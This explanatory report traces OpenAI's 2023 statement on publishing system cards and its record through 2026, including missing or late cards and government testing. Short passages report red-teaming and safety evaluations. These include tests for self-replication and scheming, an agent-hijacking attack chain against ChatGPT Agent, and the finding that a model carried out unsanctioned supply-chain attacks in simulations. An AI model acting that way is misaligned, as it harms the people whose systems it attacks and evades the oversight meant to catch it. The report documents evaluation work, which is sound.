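# OpenAI's 2023 Bletchley statement on system cards and information sharing, and its later record

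## What did OpenAI say in October 2023, and was it a promise?

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published the policy document *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* on 26 October 2023, a few days before the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The document, called the Bletchley statement here, describes how OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities, guards them against theft and informs the public about them (OpenAI, 2023). Its wording is weaker than a promise to publish a safety report, known as a system card, with every new AI system, although it has a reputation as such a promise. In one respect it is also broader than the promise OpenAI did make that year, to the White House in July.

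A system card reports the safety tests that a developer ran on an AI system, along with the system's known limits, risks and safeguards. OpenAI argued in its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), a submission to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, that a document about the model alone (the trained network), rather than the whole system, usually leaves too much out. How much harm a model does depends partly on who uses it and for what, and on whether the developer restricts access, enforces usage rules and watches for abuse. OpenAI also valued the cards because their examples give users a more grounded sense of a system's risks, and because writing them shaped its own internal practice.

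OpenAI's Bletchley statement summarised several tests of GPT-4. Outside testers put the same questions about weapons of mass destruction to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 sometimes cut research time by several hours with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough for someone to build such a weapon. Cybersecurity contractors found that the model could explain some software flaws but was poor at exploiting them. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources, and found them ineffective at it.

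### The British request

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government counted about 150 participants from governments, industry, universities and civil society. They discussed frontier AI, which the hosts defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement from the second day, lists OpenAI among the companies present.

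In September Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies. A UK government press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, names six that answered: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. A seventh, Inflection, appears on the web page of company policies that accompanied the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The request covered nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling" (deciding in advance which dangers would make a company slow down or stop), security, watermarking, misuse, the auditing of training data, and "model reporting and information sharing".

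On the same day, the UK government published its own paper on what good answers might contain. Its suggestions on model reporting were ambitious. Before training a frontier model, a developer could tell the relevant authorities what the model is for, how much computing power and what data it will use, and why the training run is safe enough to start. During training, it could send updates at each evaluation checkpoint, including any dangerous capabilities that had emerged and whether they were expected. At deployment, it could give the authorities full details and publish a transparency report, such as a model card, with vulnerabilities and commercial secrets removed. The developer could also report security and safety incidents to the authorities, including near misses and incidents not tied to a particular model, and share a more limited version with other AI companies, mostly lessons and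 best practices.

None of this was binding. The government called the paper "a potential menu for a very small number of AI organisations" and said nobody should read it as mandatory policy. It also conceded that the authorities who would receive such reports might not exist yet.

### OpenAI's six sentences

OpenAI's section on model reporting and information sharing is six sentences long. OpenAI first makes the general point that transparency is important for building accountable AI systems. It then writes, in the sentence for which the document is best known, that a "key part of our approach to accountability is publishing" a system card "for new AI systems that we deploy." It adds that the cards are meant to inform readers about the main factors affecting a system's behaviour, especially those relevant to responsible use, and that they draw on earlier research.

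The other half of the section lists system cards OpenAI had already published. OpenAI writes that it published two before the White House commitments, for GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2. It had since published one for DALL-E 3 and another for GPT-4's vision capabilities, in each case before ChatGPT users got access.

OpenAI described a practice and gave four instances of it. It did not write that it *will* publish a card for each new system, and it used no verb like "commit" or "undertake". It also set no deadline. It published the two most recent cards before release, but reported this as something it had done and stated no rule. It also did not define a "new AI system", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers an updated model or one available only to software developers. The vision card suggests that OpenAI then read the phrase broadly, since GPT-4 was already on the market and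 only image input was new.

OpenAI's six-sentence section addresses only one of the practices the government had listed under this heading, the public report at deployment. It does not mention incidents or reports to authorities at any stage.

The next section of the statement, on vulnerabilities found after a model's release, covers sharing beyond public disclosure. OpenAI wrote that it had started a working group inside the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it had founded in July with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The group would create a channel for AI labs to warn one another in confidence about dangerous capabilities. It would begin with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, self-replication, deception and manipulation. The labs would exchange evaluations and red-teaming findings (results from people who deliberately attack a model to expose its faults) where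 wider disclosure would be risky. OpenAI worded this plan cautiously, writing that the mechanism "will aim to enable" such disclosure. In October 2023 the channel was still only planned, and its intended recipients did not include governments.

This was not a promise, but readers could fairly expect the practice to continue until OpenAI announced a change. A government had asked OpenAI what its policies were, and OpenAI answered in public that publishing cards for new systems was a key part of how it held itself accountable. A company that describes a standing practice to a government and then quietly lets it lapse has misled people, even though it has broken no pledge, so the sentence should be judged by whether it stayed true.

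### An older sentence, and an edited page

OpenAI reused the sentence in its Bletchley statement from its June comment to the NTIA, changing only capital letters. That comment predates both the White House commitments and Donelan's request. The remark on transparency before that sentence is also from June. The sentence after it joins two June sentences, which explains its broken grammar ("Our system cards aim" is followed by "and draws inspiration").

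The passage's place in the June comment helps show whether it was a promise. OpenAI put it under the heading "OpenAI's Current Approaches". Elsewhere in the comment, OpenAI discussed voluntary commitments that companies might make. Its examples were pre-deployment testing, content provenance (ways to show where an image or recording came from), and trust and safety, and did not include system cards. However, one line in the comment comes closer to admitting an obligation than anything in the October text. OpenAI thought it "reasonable for external stakeholders to expect information on these topics", meaning a system's impacts and the measures taken against its risks. OpenAI left that line out of the Bletchley statement, perhaps simply to save space.

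The copy quoted here is an unofficial one from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, and it differs in at least one place from what OpenAI first published. On the eve of the summit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI, published *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, which quotes OpenAI explaining why it called its forthcoming risk policy a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". In the AGORA copy, the same sentence has "Preparedness Framework", the name under which OpenAI released the policy in December 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, a companion post from the same day as the statement, still has the old name. OpenAI evidently updated the statement after renaming the policy.

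Whether it also changed the reporting section is unverified, because no archived copy from October 2023 has surfaced. The indirect evidence suggests it did not. The key sentence matches the June wording, which a later rewrite would probably have changed, and the list of cards ends with GPT-4's vision capabilities, although OpenAI issued more cards afterwards. The copy also seems faithful to the official page elsewhere. Its passage about web crawlers matches the one that Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes from OpenAI's site.

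### The promise OpenAI did make

OpenAI's real commitments date from 21 July 2023, when it and six other companies agreed to a list of eight that the Biden administration had negotiated. The text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and its wording is unlike that of the October statement. The sixth commitment is more or less a specification for a system card. In it, the companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should cover safety evaluations (including those for dangerous capabilities, as far as the company can responsibly disclose them), limitations that affect appropriate use, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

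The second commitment, on information sharing, requires less than its title suggests. Companies commit to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards. The forum "can" then help them exchange information about new capabilities and threats, and they will engage closely with governments "as appropriate". OpenAI met the first part within five days, when it announced the Frontier Model Forum jointly with Anthropic and the other founders on 26 July (Anthropic, 2023).

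The weak point of the reporting commitment is the phrase "within scope". Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 given as the models to beat. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's advisory, read this as covering only the next generation of models. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, spelled out the consequence: CNAS (2023) pointed out that a company could release any number of systems as capable as GPT-4, or less capable, without the commitments applying. (The information-sharing commitment mentions no particular models, so the scope clause arguably leaves it alone.)

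"Current" is ambiguous too. If it means as of July 2023, companies committed to publishing a report on every significant model that surpasses GPT-4, for as long as the commitments last. If it means at the time of each release, they committed to reporting only on models that beat everything else on the market, which would exclude most releases.

Two months later, eight more companies signed a version with a different test. The September document, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers a model if it is more powerful than the best one the same company has already produced. OpenAI's page *Moving AI governance forward* carries the July wording. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the White House as modifying the scope of the commitments, which might suggest that the new test replaced the old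 one for everybody, but OpenAI's page doesn't reflect that. The two tests give different results when a rival is ahead. If OpenAI releases a model that beats its own previous best but not the rival's, the September test requires a report, and the July test, if its frontier moves as new models come out, does not. Neither test covers a smaller, cheaper model that is less powerful than the company's own best.

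Wang and colleagues also found much of the wording too vague to show what would count as fulfilling the commitments, and noted that nobody had set up a way to monitor whether they were fulfilled. Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien had raised a similar doubt at the time in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They thought it unclear how much force the commitments would have without legislation behind them.

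OpenAI's loose description thus covered all the models, but only a few fell under its firm pledge. OpenAI's own writing makes the two easy to confuse. The Bletchley statement dates its system cards by whether they came before or after the White House commitments, and it describes the weapons-related testing of DALL-E 3 as within the scope of those commitments. In the companion post, OpenAI said that for the summit it had "detailed our progress on frontier AI safety", including work under the commitments, so the Bletchley statement was a progress report on promises made elsewhere.

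OpenAI later made it even less clear whether the statement was a promise. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), which OpenAI prepared for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, refers to the "voluntary commitments made at previous summits" and names Bletchley as one of them. Anyone who calls the 2023 statement a commitment can therefore cite OpenAI in support. But the update also describes the practice more narrowly, saying that OpenAI "regularly publishes system cards for new frontier AI systems". The 2023 sentence did not include the word "frontier", and "regularly" is looser than a card for each new system.

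Whether a missing safety report counts as a lapse depends on which text the release is judged against. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report in spring 2025, Fortune (2025) judged the omission against the White House commitments. Google could hardly rely on their "current industry frontier" clause, since it was promoting the model as its most capable yet. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released without a system card that April, is a harder case, and CyberScoop mentioned the clause in its coverage. The clause is irrelevant under the Bletchley wording, because GPT-4.1 was a new AI system and OpenAI deployed it.

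### How reviewers marked the answers

Within days, a group led from Cambridge graded the companies' responses. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues report that 15 reviewers compared six companies' policies with the 42 practices in the government's paper. The reviewers gave 2 points if a policy met a practice, 1 if it maybe did and 0 if it did not, and at least two people assigned and checked each score. OpenAI got 74%, or about 62 of the 84 possible points. Anthropic got the highest score, 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75% each. Amazon got 58% and Meta 48%.

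OpenAI lost most of its points on responsible capability scaling because it had not yet published its risk policy. The reviewers found that no company had done particularly well on sharing information with government authorities. This is consistent with OpenAI's text, whose reporting section doesn't mention the subject.

The percentages have limitations. The reviewers called the 42 items "best practice" that companies "should be following", which is firmer than the government's description of them as a menu. OpenAI also dated its answer a day before the government published the detailed list, so unless it had seen a draft, some of its zeros may only mean that it had not been asked those questions in that form. Most importantly, the reviewers scored what companies had written and did not check what the companies did.

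Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote most of its commentary on the policies, ranked OpenAI's second to Anthropic's but would have failed every company because he thought all of them were imposing huge and unnecessary risks. His colleague Matthew Gray, who had read the policies more closely, rated OpenAI's and Anthropic's about equal and doubted that such comparisons could show much. Gray wrote that there is not much in these documents to evaluate unless a company disputes the request or gives a plainly bad answer, and that a meaningful judgement would have to draw on the companies' track records.

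## Which launches had no system card, or a late one?

GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, is the one clear case since the Bletchley statement of an OpenAI model that never got a system card. GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, is probably another. Two cards came late, GPT-4o's by about three months and the one for deep research by some weeks. OpenAI did much better in the second half of 2026, when it published a card, or an addition to an existing card, on launch day for every main model but one.

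The exact launch dates from July to October 2026 come from OpenAI's index of its releases, and the 17 November date comes from Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Where a card's date includes a day, OpenAI put that date on the card. "With launch" marks a card that OpenAI wrote to accompany a launch whose exact day is less certain.

| System | Launch | System card | Gap |
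|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | None in OpenAI's 2025 list | No card listed |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | August 2024 | About 3 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | December 2024 | Same month |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Weeks after launch | Weeks |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | With launch |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | No card |
| o3 | April 2025 | April 2025 | Same month |
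| GPT-5 | August 2025 | August 2025 | Same month |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | With launch |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | With launch |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | With launch |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | With launch |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 0 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 days |
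| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 (appendix) | 0 days |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 (addendum) | 0 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 0 days |

### GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo within weeks of telling the British government that it publishes system cards for new systems. In its February 2025 update, OpenAI listed the cards it had released since signing the White House commitments. The list has cards for DALL-E 3, GPT-4's vision capabilities, GPT-4o, o1, Sora (a video generator) and Operator (an agent that uses a web browser), but none for GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI didn't call the list complete, so the omission doesn't prove that no card existed, but the update was meant to show progress on its commitments, so OpenAI had every reason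 to mention one.

OpenAI gave GPT-4's image input a separate system card, even though GPT-4 already had one. This weakens any argument that GPT-4 Turbo didn't need its own card because it was an upgrade to GPT-4 rather than a new system.

OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August 2024, about three months after it released the model. In a statement of 21 May 2024 for the AI Seoul Summit, OpenAI (2024) wrote that more than 70 outside experts had helped to assess GPT-4o's risks. It later added, in its answers to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, which asks AI developers about their safety practices, that these testers had worked with various snapshots of the model for several months before deployment. OpenAI therefore had a good deal to report in May, so a lack of testing doesn't explain the delay.

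The Seoul statement also lists ten safety practices that OpenAI said it was using and improving. Publishing system cards is not among them, though seven months earlier OpenAI had called it a key part of its accountability. The omission may mean little, but including system cards would have been awkward that month because the company's newest model had no card.

### Deep research

In February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes up what it finds, to a limited group of users. It published the system card some weeks later. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, treated this as a failure to publish on time and grouped it with Google's missing report for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's thin one for Llama 4. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told them that such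 failures were "particularly disappointing" because the companies had volunteered to produce the reports.

Before the criticism, OpenAI had written in its 7 February update that it would describe deep research's safeguards in a system card "before we expand access." By this account, the first release was a limited stage, and the card was due before the next one.

Both accounts can be right, because Nolan and Kahn measured from the first release and did not say when access widened. If the card came before the wider release, OpenAI did what it had said it would do, but its first users still went weeks without a card. The Bletchley wording set no deadline, so a late card doesn't contradict it, though the two most recent cards OpenAI cited there had come out before release.

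OpenAI has since handled limited releases differently. It ran a limited preview of GPT-5.6 before the general launch in July 2026, and wrote a system card for the preview itself. In the card, OpenAI said that testing would continue as it worked towards broader availability. It could presumably have done something similar for deep research.

### Which version did the o1 card test?

A system card published on launch day can still describe a slightly different model from the one released, because developers keep adjusting a model until launch, while outside testers need weeks with it. For example, OpenAI says GPT-4o's testers saw snapshots with training and safety measures at different stages of completion.

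The published summaries do not show whether the tests of o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released in December 2024, were run on the released version. OpenAI told the OECD that the o1 system card includes tests by two outside groups. Apollo Research looked for scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims its developer did not give it), and METR measured how well the model worked autonomously and on AI research tasks. OpenAI's February 2025 update adds that the US and UK AI Safety Institutes evaluated both o1 and its earlier preview version, but it does not specify which snapshot any of these groups tested. A mismatch would matter most for the outside results, because readers tend to trust them more than a company's own.

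OpenAI has become more open about which version of a model its published scores describe. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores published at a model's launch are for the version tested at the time, and that its own comparisons may use later versions of older models.

### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025, along with two smaller versions, mini and nano. It published no system card. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) reports OpenAI's reason, which was that GPT-4.1 was not a "frontier" model and so did not need one.

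An OpenAI spokesperson gave a fuller defence to the trade publication CyberScoop, citing two of the company's documents, according to its article *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. The first was the newly revised Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. The cited passage covers deployments with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address. The second was OpenAI's 2023 page on the White House commitments, which limits them to models more powerful than the current industry frontier.

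The framework passage is about which launches need a new assessment of severe risks, and the limit in the 2023 page applies to the White House commitments. Neither is about when OpenAI publishes system cards, and OpenAI had described its system card practice to the British government without either restriction. The spokesperson's answer reasonably explains why GPT-4.1 may have posed little catastrophic risk, but not why the practice no longer covered the model.

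CyberScoop also noted that OpenAI had published safety reports with its earlier fine-tuned models (models made by further training an existing one). The omission is therefore less likely to reflect a settled rule that such models don't need reports.

With no system card for GPT-4.1, outsiders ran their own tests. SplxAI, a company that sells security testing for AI, built a financial-advice chatbot with 11 safety rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. It found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. Part of the gap arose because SplxAI first used instructions it had written for GPT-4o. Adding OpenAI's recommended wording did not help, but results improved when the researchers wrote new instructions from scratch, which took four to five hours. The finding is therefore more about switching models without changing anything else than about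 GPT-4.1 at its best. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, expected many businesses to switch this way because OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as a sort of successor to GPT-4o.

A month after GPT-4.1 launched, VentureBeat reported that OpenAI was adding it to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and making GPT-4.1 mini the default for everyone, including free users, in place of GPT-4o mini. Michelle Pokrass, who led the relevant research team, wrote that the company had meant to keep the model for developers but that users had asked for it. OpenAI had released the model to developers in April without a system card, and the case for writing one became stronger in May because ordinary users were now getting the model.

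### What the Safety Evaluations Hub reports

The same month, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results for its models. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* describes the hub as an extension of the system cards, which cover a model's safety at launch, while OpenAI would keep the hub up to date. A copy of OpenAI's *evaluations hub* text makes the same distinction and adds that the cards already include the hub's evaluations.

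The hub reports how often a model produces content OpenAI prohibits, how well it resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safety training), how often it makes factual errors, and whether it puts OpenAI's and developers' instructions above those of users.

GPT-4.1's safety results were uneven. VentureBeat reported a score of 0.99 on OpenAI's standard test of whether answers are safe, and 0.86 on harder prompts. The model scored 0.96 against jailbreaks written by people, but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, behind both o3 and the much smaller GPT-4o mini. A developer choosing a model in April would have wanted to know the StrongReject score, and a system card on launch day would have been the obvious place to publish it.

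A full card would also have gone beyond these scores to include material that the hub's four categories don't cover. The o1 card, published four months before GPT-4.1 was released, included findings from outside testers. In the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI assessed whether the model could help with biological threats, partly by comparing it with PhD scientists on fixing faulty laboratory procedures. OpenAI also explained why its three cybersecurity tests fall short of real attacks. One, for instance, uses a simulated network with no active defenders.

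Tests of GPT-4.1 for severe dangers might have found little new, because OpenAI published a system card for o3, a stronger reasoning model, in the same month. Without a card for GPT-4.1, readers probably missed more about the everyday risks that SplxAI looked for, and about the model's weak points as OpenAI saw them.

OpenAI's own later practice went against the argument that a specialised model needs less reporting. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a coding model that OpenAI did not intend for general chat. OpenAI still published the usual conversational safety scores for it, partly "for consistency with our general practice," while saying that they didn't reflect the model's real-world risk. GPT-4.1 was also built with coding in mind, but it did end up in general chat.

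### GPT-4.1 against each wording

OpenAI broke no pledge by releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card, but its Bletchley description of its own practice was no longer accurate. That description covers "new AI systems that we deploy," and GPT-4.1 was a separately named model that OpenAI sold to developers and then added to ChatGPT. The best counterargument is that a fine-tuned successor isn't a new system, but OpenAI's earlier cards for image input and for fine-tuned models count against this.

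The White House commitments required a report on GPT-4.1 only if it was more powerful than the "current industry frontier", and the answer depends on the date of that frontier. Against the frontier of July 2023, GPT-4.1 would very likely fall within scope, since it scored 21.4 percentage points higher on a standard software engineering test than GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. The hub's figures would not have been enough for that report, because the commitments also ask for a discussion of dangerous capabilities and of fairness and bias. If the frontier moves with the industry, GPT-4.1 falls outside. It was weaker than OpenAI's reasoning models, and VentureBeat judged that it lacked GPT-4.5's breadth of knowledge. OpenAI evidently uses the moving frontier, or its spokesperson would not have cited the clause. Nolan and Kahn also read the pledge as covering models more powerful than the state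 of the art at the time.

The Seoul commitments, which OpenAI and other companies made in May 2024, set looser requirements for documents. According to Nolan and Kahn, companies agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. They also agreed to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their safety evaluations, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Companies should still share details too sensitive to publish with their home governments. They were also to explain how, "if at all," outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing risks.

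These terms concern frontier models, so they wouldn't cover GPT-4.1 if we accept OpenAI's reason for skipping the card. Even for models they do cover, the quoted terms don't require a separate report at each launch. A company could meet much of the Seoul text with a general policy and a page of test results. The missing card therefore isn't a clear breach.

OpenAI's February 2025 wording mentions only "new frontier AI systems". This is the easiest version for OpenAI to satisfy, because it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model. OpenAI published the update about two months before GPT-4.1 came out, so it did not invent the narrower wording to excuse the missing card.

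OpenAI did, however, narrow the wording to cover fewer systems without telling readers, in a document that said it remained committed to what it had promised at Bletchley and Seoul. The list of system cards that follows suggests broader coverage, since it includes Sora, a video generator, and Operator, a browsing agent, neither of which is obviously more powerful overall than the industry frontier. A reader in February would hardly have guessed that OpenAI's next big general-purpose language model for developers would have no system card.

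Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made a similar complaint about a related commitment on testing fine-tuned models. In remarks quoted by CyberScoop, Adler accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests are needed, and thought it better to drop a commitment than to keep it and not follow it, but wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed off. OpenAI could have met the same standard for system cards with one sentence in the February update.

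### Cards on time, and some loose ends

OpenAI published system cards for most of its other launches. GPT-4.5 had one when it was released as a research preview in February 2025, so the lapse with GPT-4.1 two months later did not mean that OpenAI had stopped publishing them. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) accompanied the first launch that OpenAI treated as having high cybersecurity capability. The later dispute over that model under California's SB 53 was not about a missing card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) followed in March.

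Since July 2026, OpenAI's system cards have been on time and have covered more than its flagship models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the flagship and two cheaper models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the model's release to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, with other paying customers to follow over the next few days. The card came out the same day, before most users could try the model. It discloses some unwelcome findings, including that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the company's new frontier model and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work. In 2025, OpenAI might have released a model like Sol without a card on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

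OpenAI now publishes documents for smaller changes too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October update to two models that were only weeks old. Recent entries on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page include a card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. This scope is closer to the 2023 sentence than to the 2025 one.

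OpenAI published Astra's system card on launch day but later revised it. It rewrote parts of the alignment section, adding that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Then, nineteen days after launch, it changed the model's scores on a health test because it had set up the evaluation wrongly. OpenAI recorded these changes in a dated log at the top of the card, so readers can compare its original claims with its current ones.

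GPT-6.1 Sol is the only main launch of this period whose system card status is unclear. OpenAI released it on 29 September, and *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* has a section on deploying it safely. The Astra card's change log has an entry for the same day, but it covers a different product, the always-on agents OpenAI calls dots. OpenAI may well have covered GPT-6.1 Sol in a separate document.

The "Pro" variants are harder to assess. They spend more computing power on each answer, which could make them more capable than the version OpenAI tested. OpenAI's introduction to the GPT-5.2 card gives short names for the Instant and Thinking versions but none for a Pro version. For GPT-5.5, the tracking site ConductAtlas preserves a line from OpenAI's card page about safeguards for offering both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro to developers. So OpenAI considered the Pro version in at least one case, but the line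 doesn't establish that it tested that version separately for dangerous capabilities.

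## What has OpenAI shared with governments and other developers?

Anyone can check on launch day whether OpenAI has published a system card, but warnings to rivals or governments about something dangerous are usually confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI has sent none or many. The public knows a fair amount about the tests that American and British government institutes have run on OpenAI's models. It knows little about warnings between companies, and until December 2026 it knew almost nothing about warnings to governments.

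### Tests by the US and UK institutes

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the terms in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's "major new models" before and after release. According to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024), the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies and to work on its recommendations with its UK counterpart. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding. The word "major" also leaves a company some room to decide which models count.

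OpenAI says both institutes tested o1-preview and then o1. The o1 tests are the best documented. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarises them, and a technical report of more than 30 pages by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives each institute's methods and results. The UK institute announced the evaluation on 18 December 2024, 13 days after OpenAI released the model. The system card says that the tests took place but that OpenAI had "not included" them. The card and the technical report both call the tested model only "a version of" o1.

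Earlier in 2024, press reports suggested that the UK institute was struggling to get access to models before release. UK AISI's list of publications doesn't settle whether this was true of OpenAI. The institute wrote in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing, and in May it published results for "leading AI models", but its summaries of that work don't name the developers. The first pre-deployment evaluation of an OpenAI model on the list covers o1 and came 13 months after the Bletchley summit. OpenAI's February 2025 progress update mentions government tests of only o1-preview and o1. If either institute had tested GPT-4o before its release, OpenAI would have had good reason to include that too.

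In 2025 OpenAI worked more closely with the institutes, and the work was less tied to launches. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects with them. By then the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the British one had become the AI Security Institute (AISI).

CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user, and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker feeds an AI agent instructions that take over its behaviour. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged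 in. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

The UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models with some guardrails removed. The testers could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety-monitoring models, and OpenAI turned off the system that would normally ban their accounts. The two teams met roughly weekly, and the institute filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By the end, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Finding an attack that worked universally took sophisticated techniques and triggered many alerts.

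| Model or product | Government tester | Access before release | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | US and UK institutes | Unclear | OpenAI's statement that tests took place |
| o1 | US and UK institutes | Yes | Joint technical report, December 2024 |
| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI and UK institute | Yes, with CAISI's attack tests after release | Summary of flaws and fixes, September 2025 |
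| GPT-5 | UK institute | Yes, to its biological safeguards | Summary of the work, September 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | UK institute | Unclear | Results of cyberattack tests, spring 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK institute | Unclear | Results of simulated tests, 28 September 2026 |

OpenAI argues that ongoing work of this kind can achieve more than a single evaluation before launch. That is plausible, since the UK institute's tests led to fixes while OpenAI was still building the safeguards. But the public can check less of the 2025 work than of the o1 tests, which produced a report with scores. Most of the detail about the 2025 work comes from OpenAI, though the UK institute published its own account a day later.

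The UK institute does publish results that are awkward for OpenAI. Twenty-five days after GPT-6 Astra's launch, it published its finding that the model, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute also found GPT-5.5 to be among the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. In its summaries of these two evaluations, the institute doesn't say whether it had the models before release, which was the subject of the 2024 US agreement.

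### The channel between companies

In October 2023 OpenAI described a channel for confidential warnings, which took another 17 months to become a signed agreement. OpenAI's February 2025 update on its commitments still credited the Frontier Model Forum only with best practices and a safety research fund, and did not mention the channel. On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an information-sharing agreement. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the Forum had spent the past year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on the scope of the sharing and on legal protections.

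The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models
- "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development, cyberattacks or autonomous action

OpenAI had described the last of these to the British government. Its plan covered disclosure "among frontier labs and other AI labs", but the Forum's agreement restricted sharing to members. In June 2026 the Forum's director told a congressional subcommittee that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). No Chinese developer is a member, so OpenAI cannot use the agreement to warn one.

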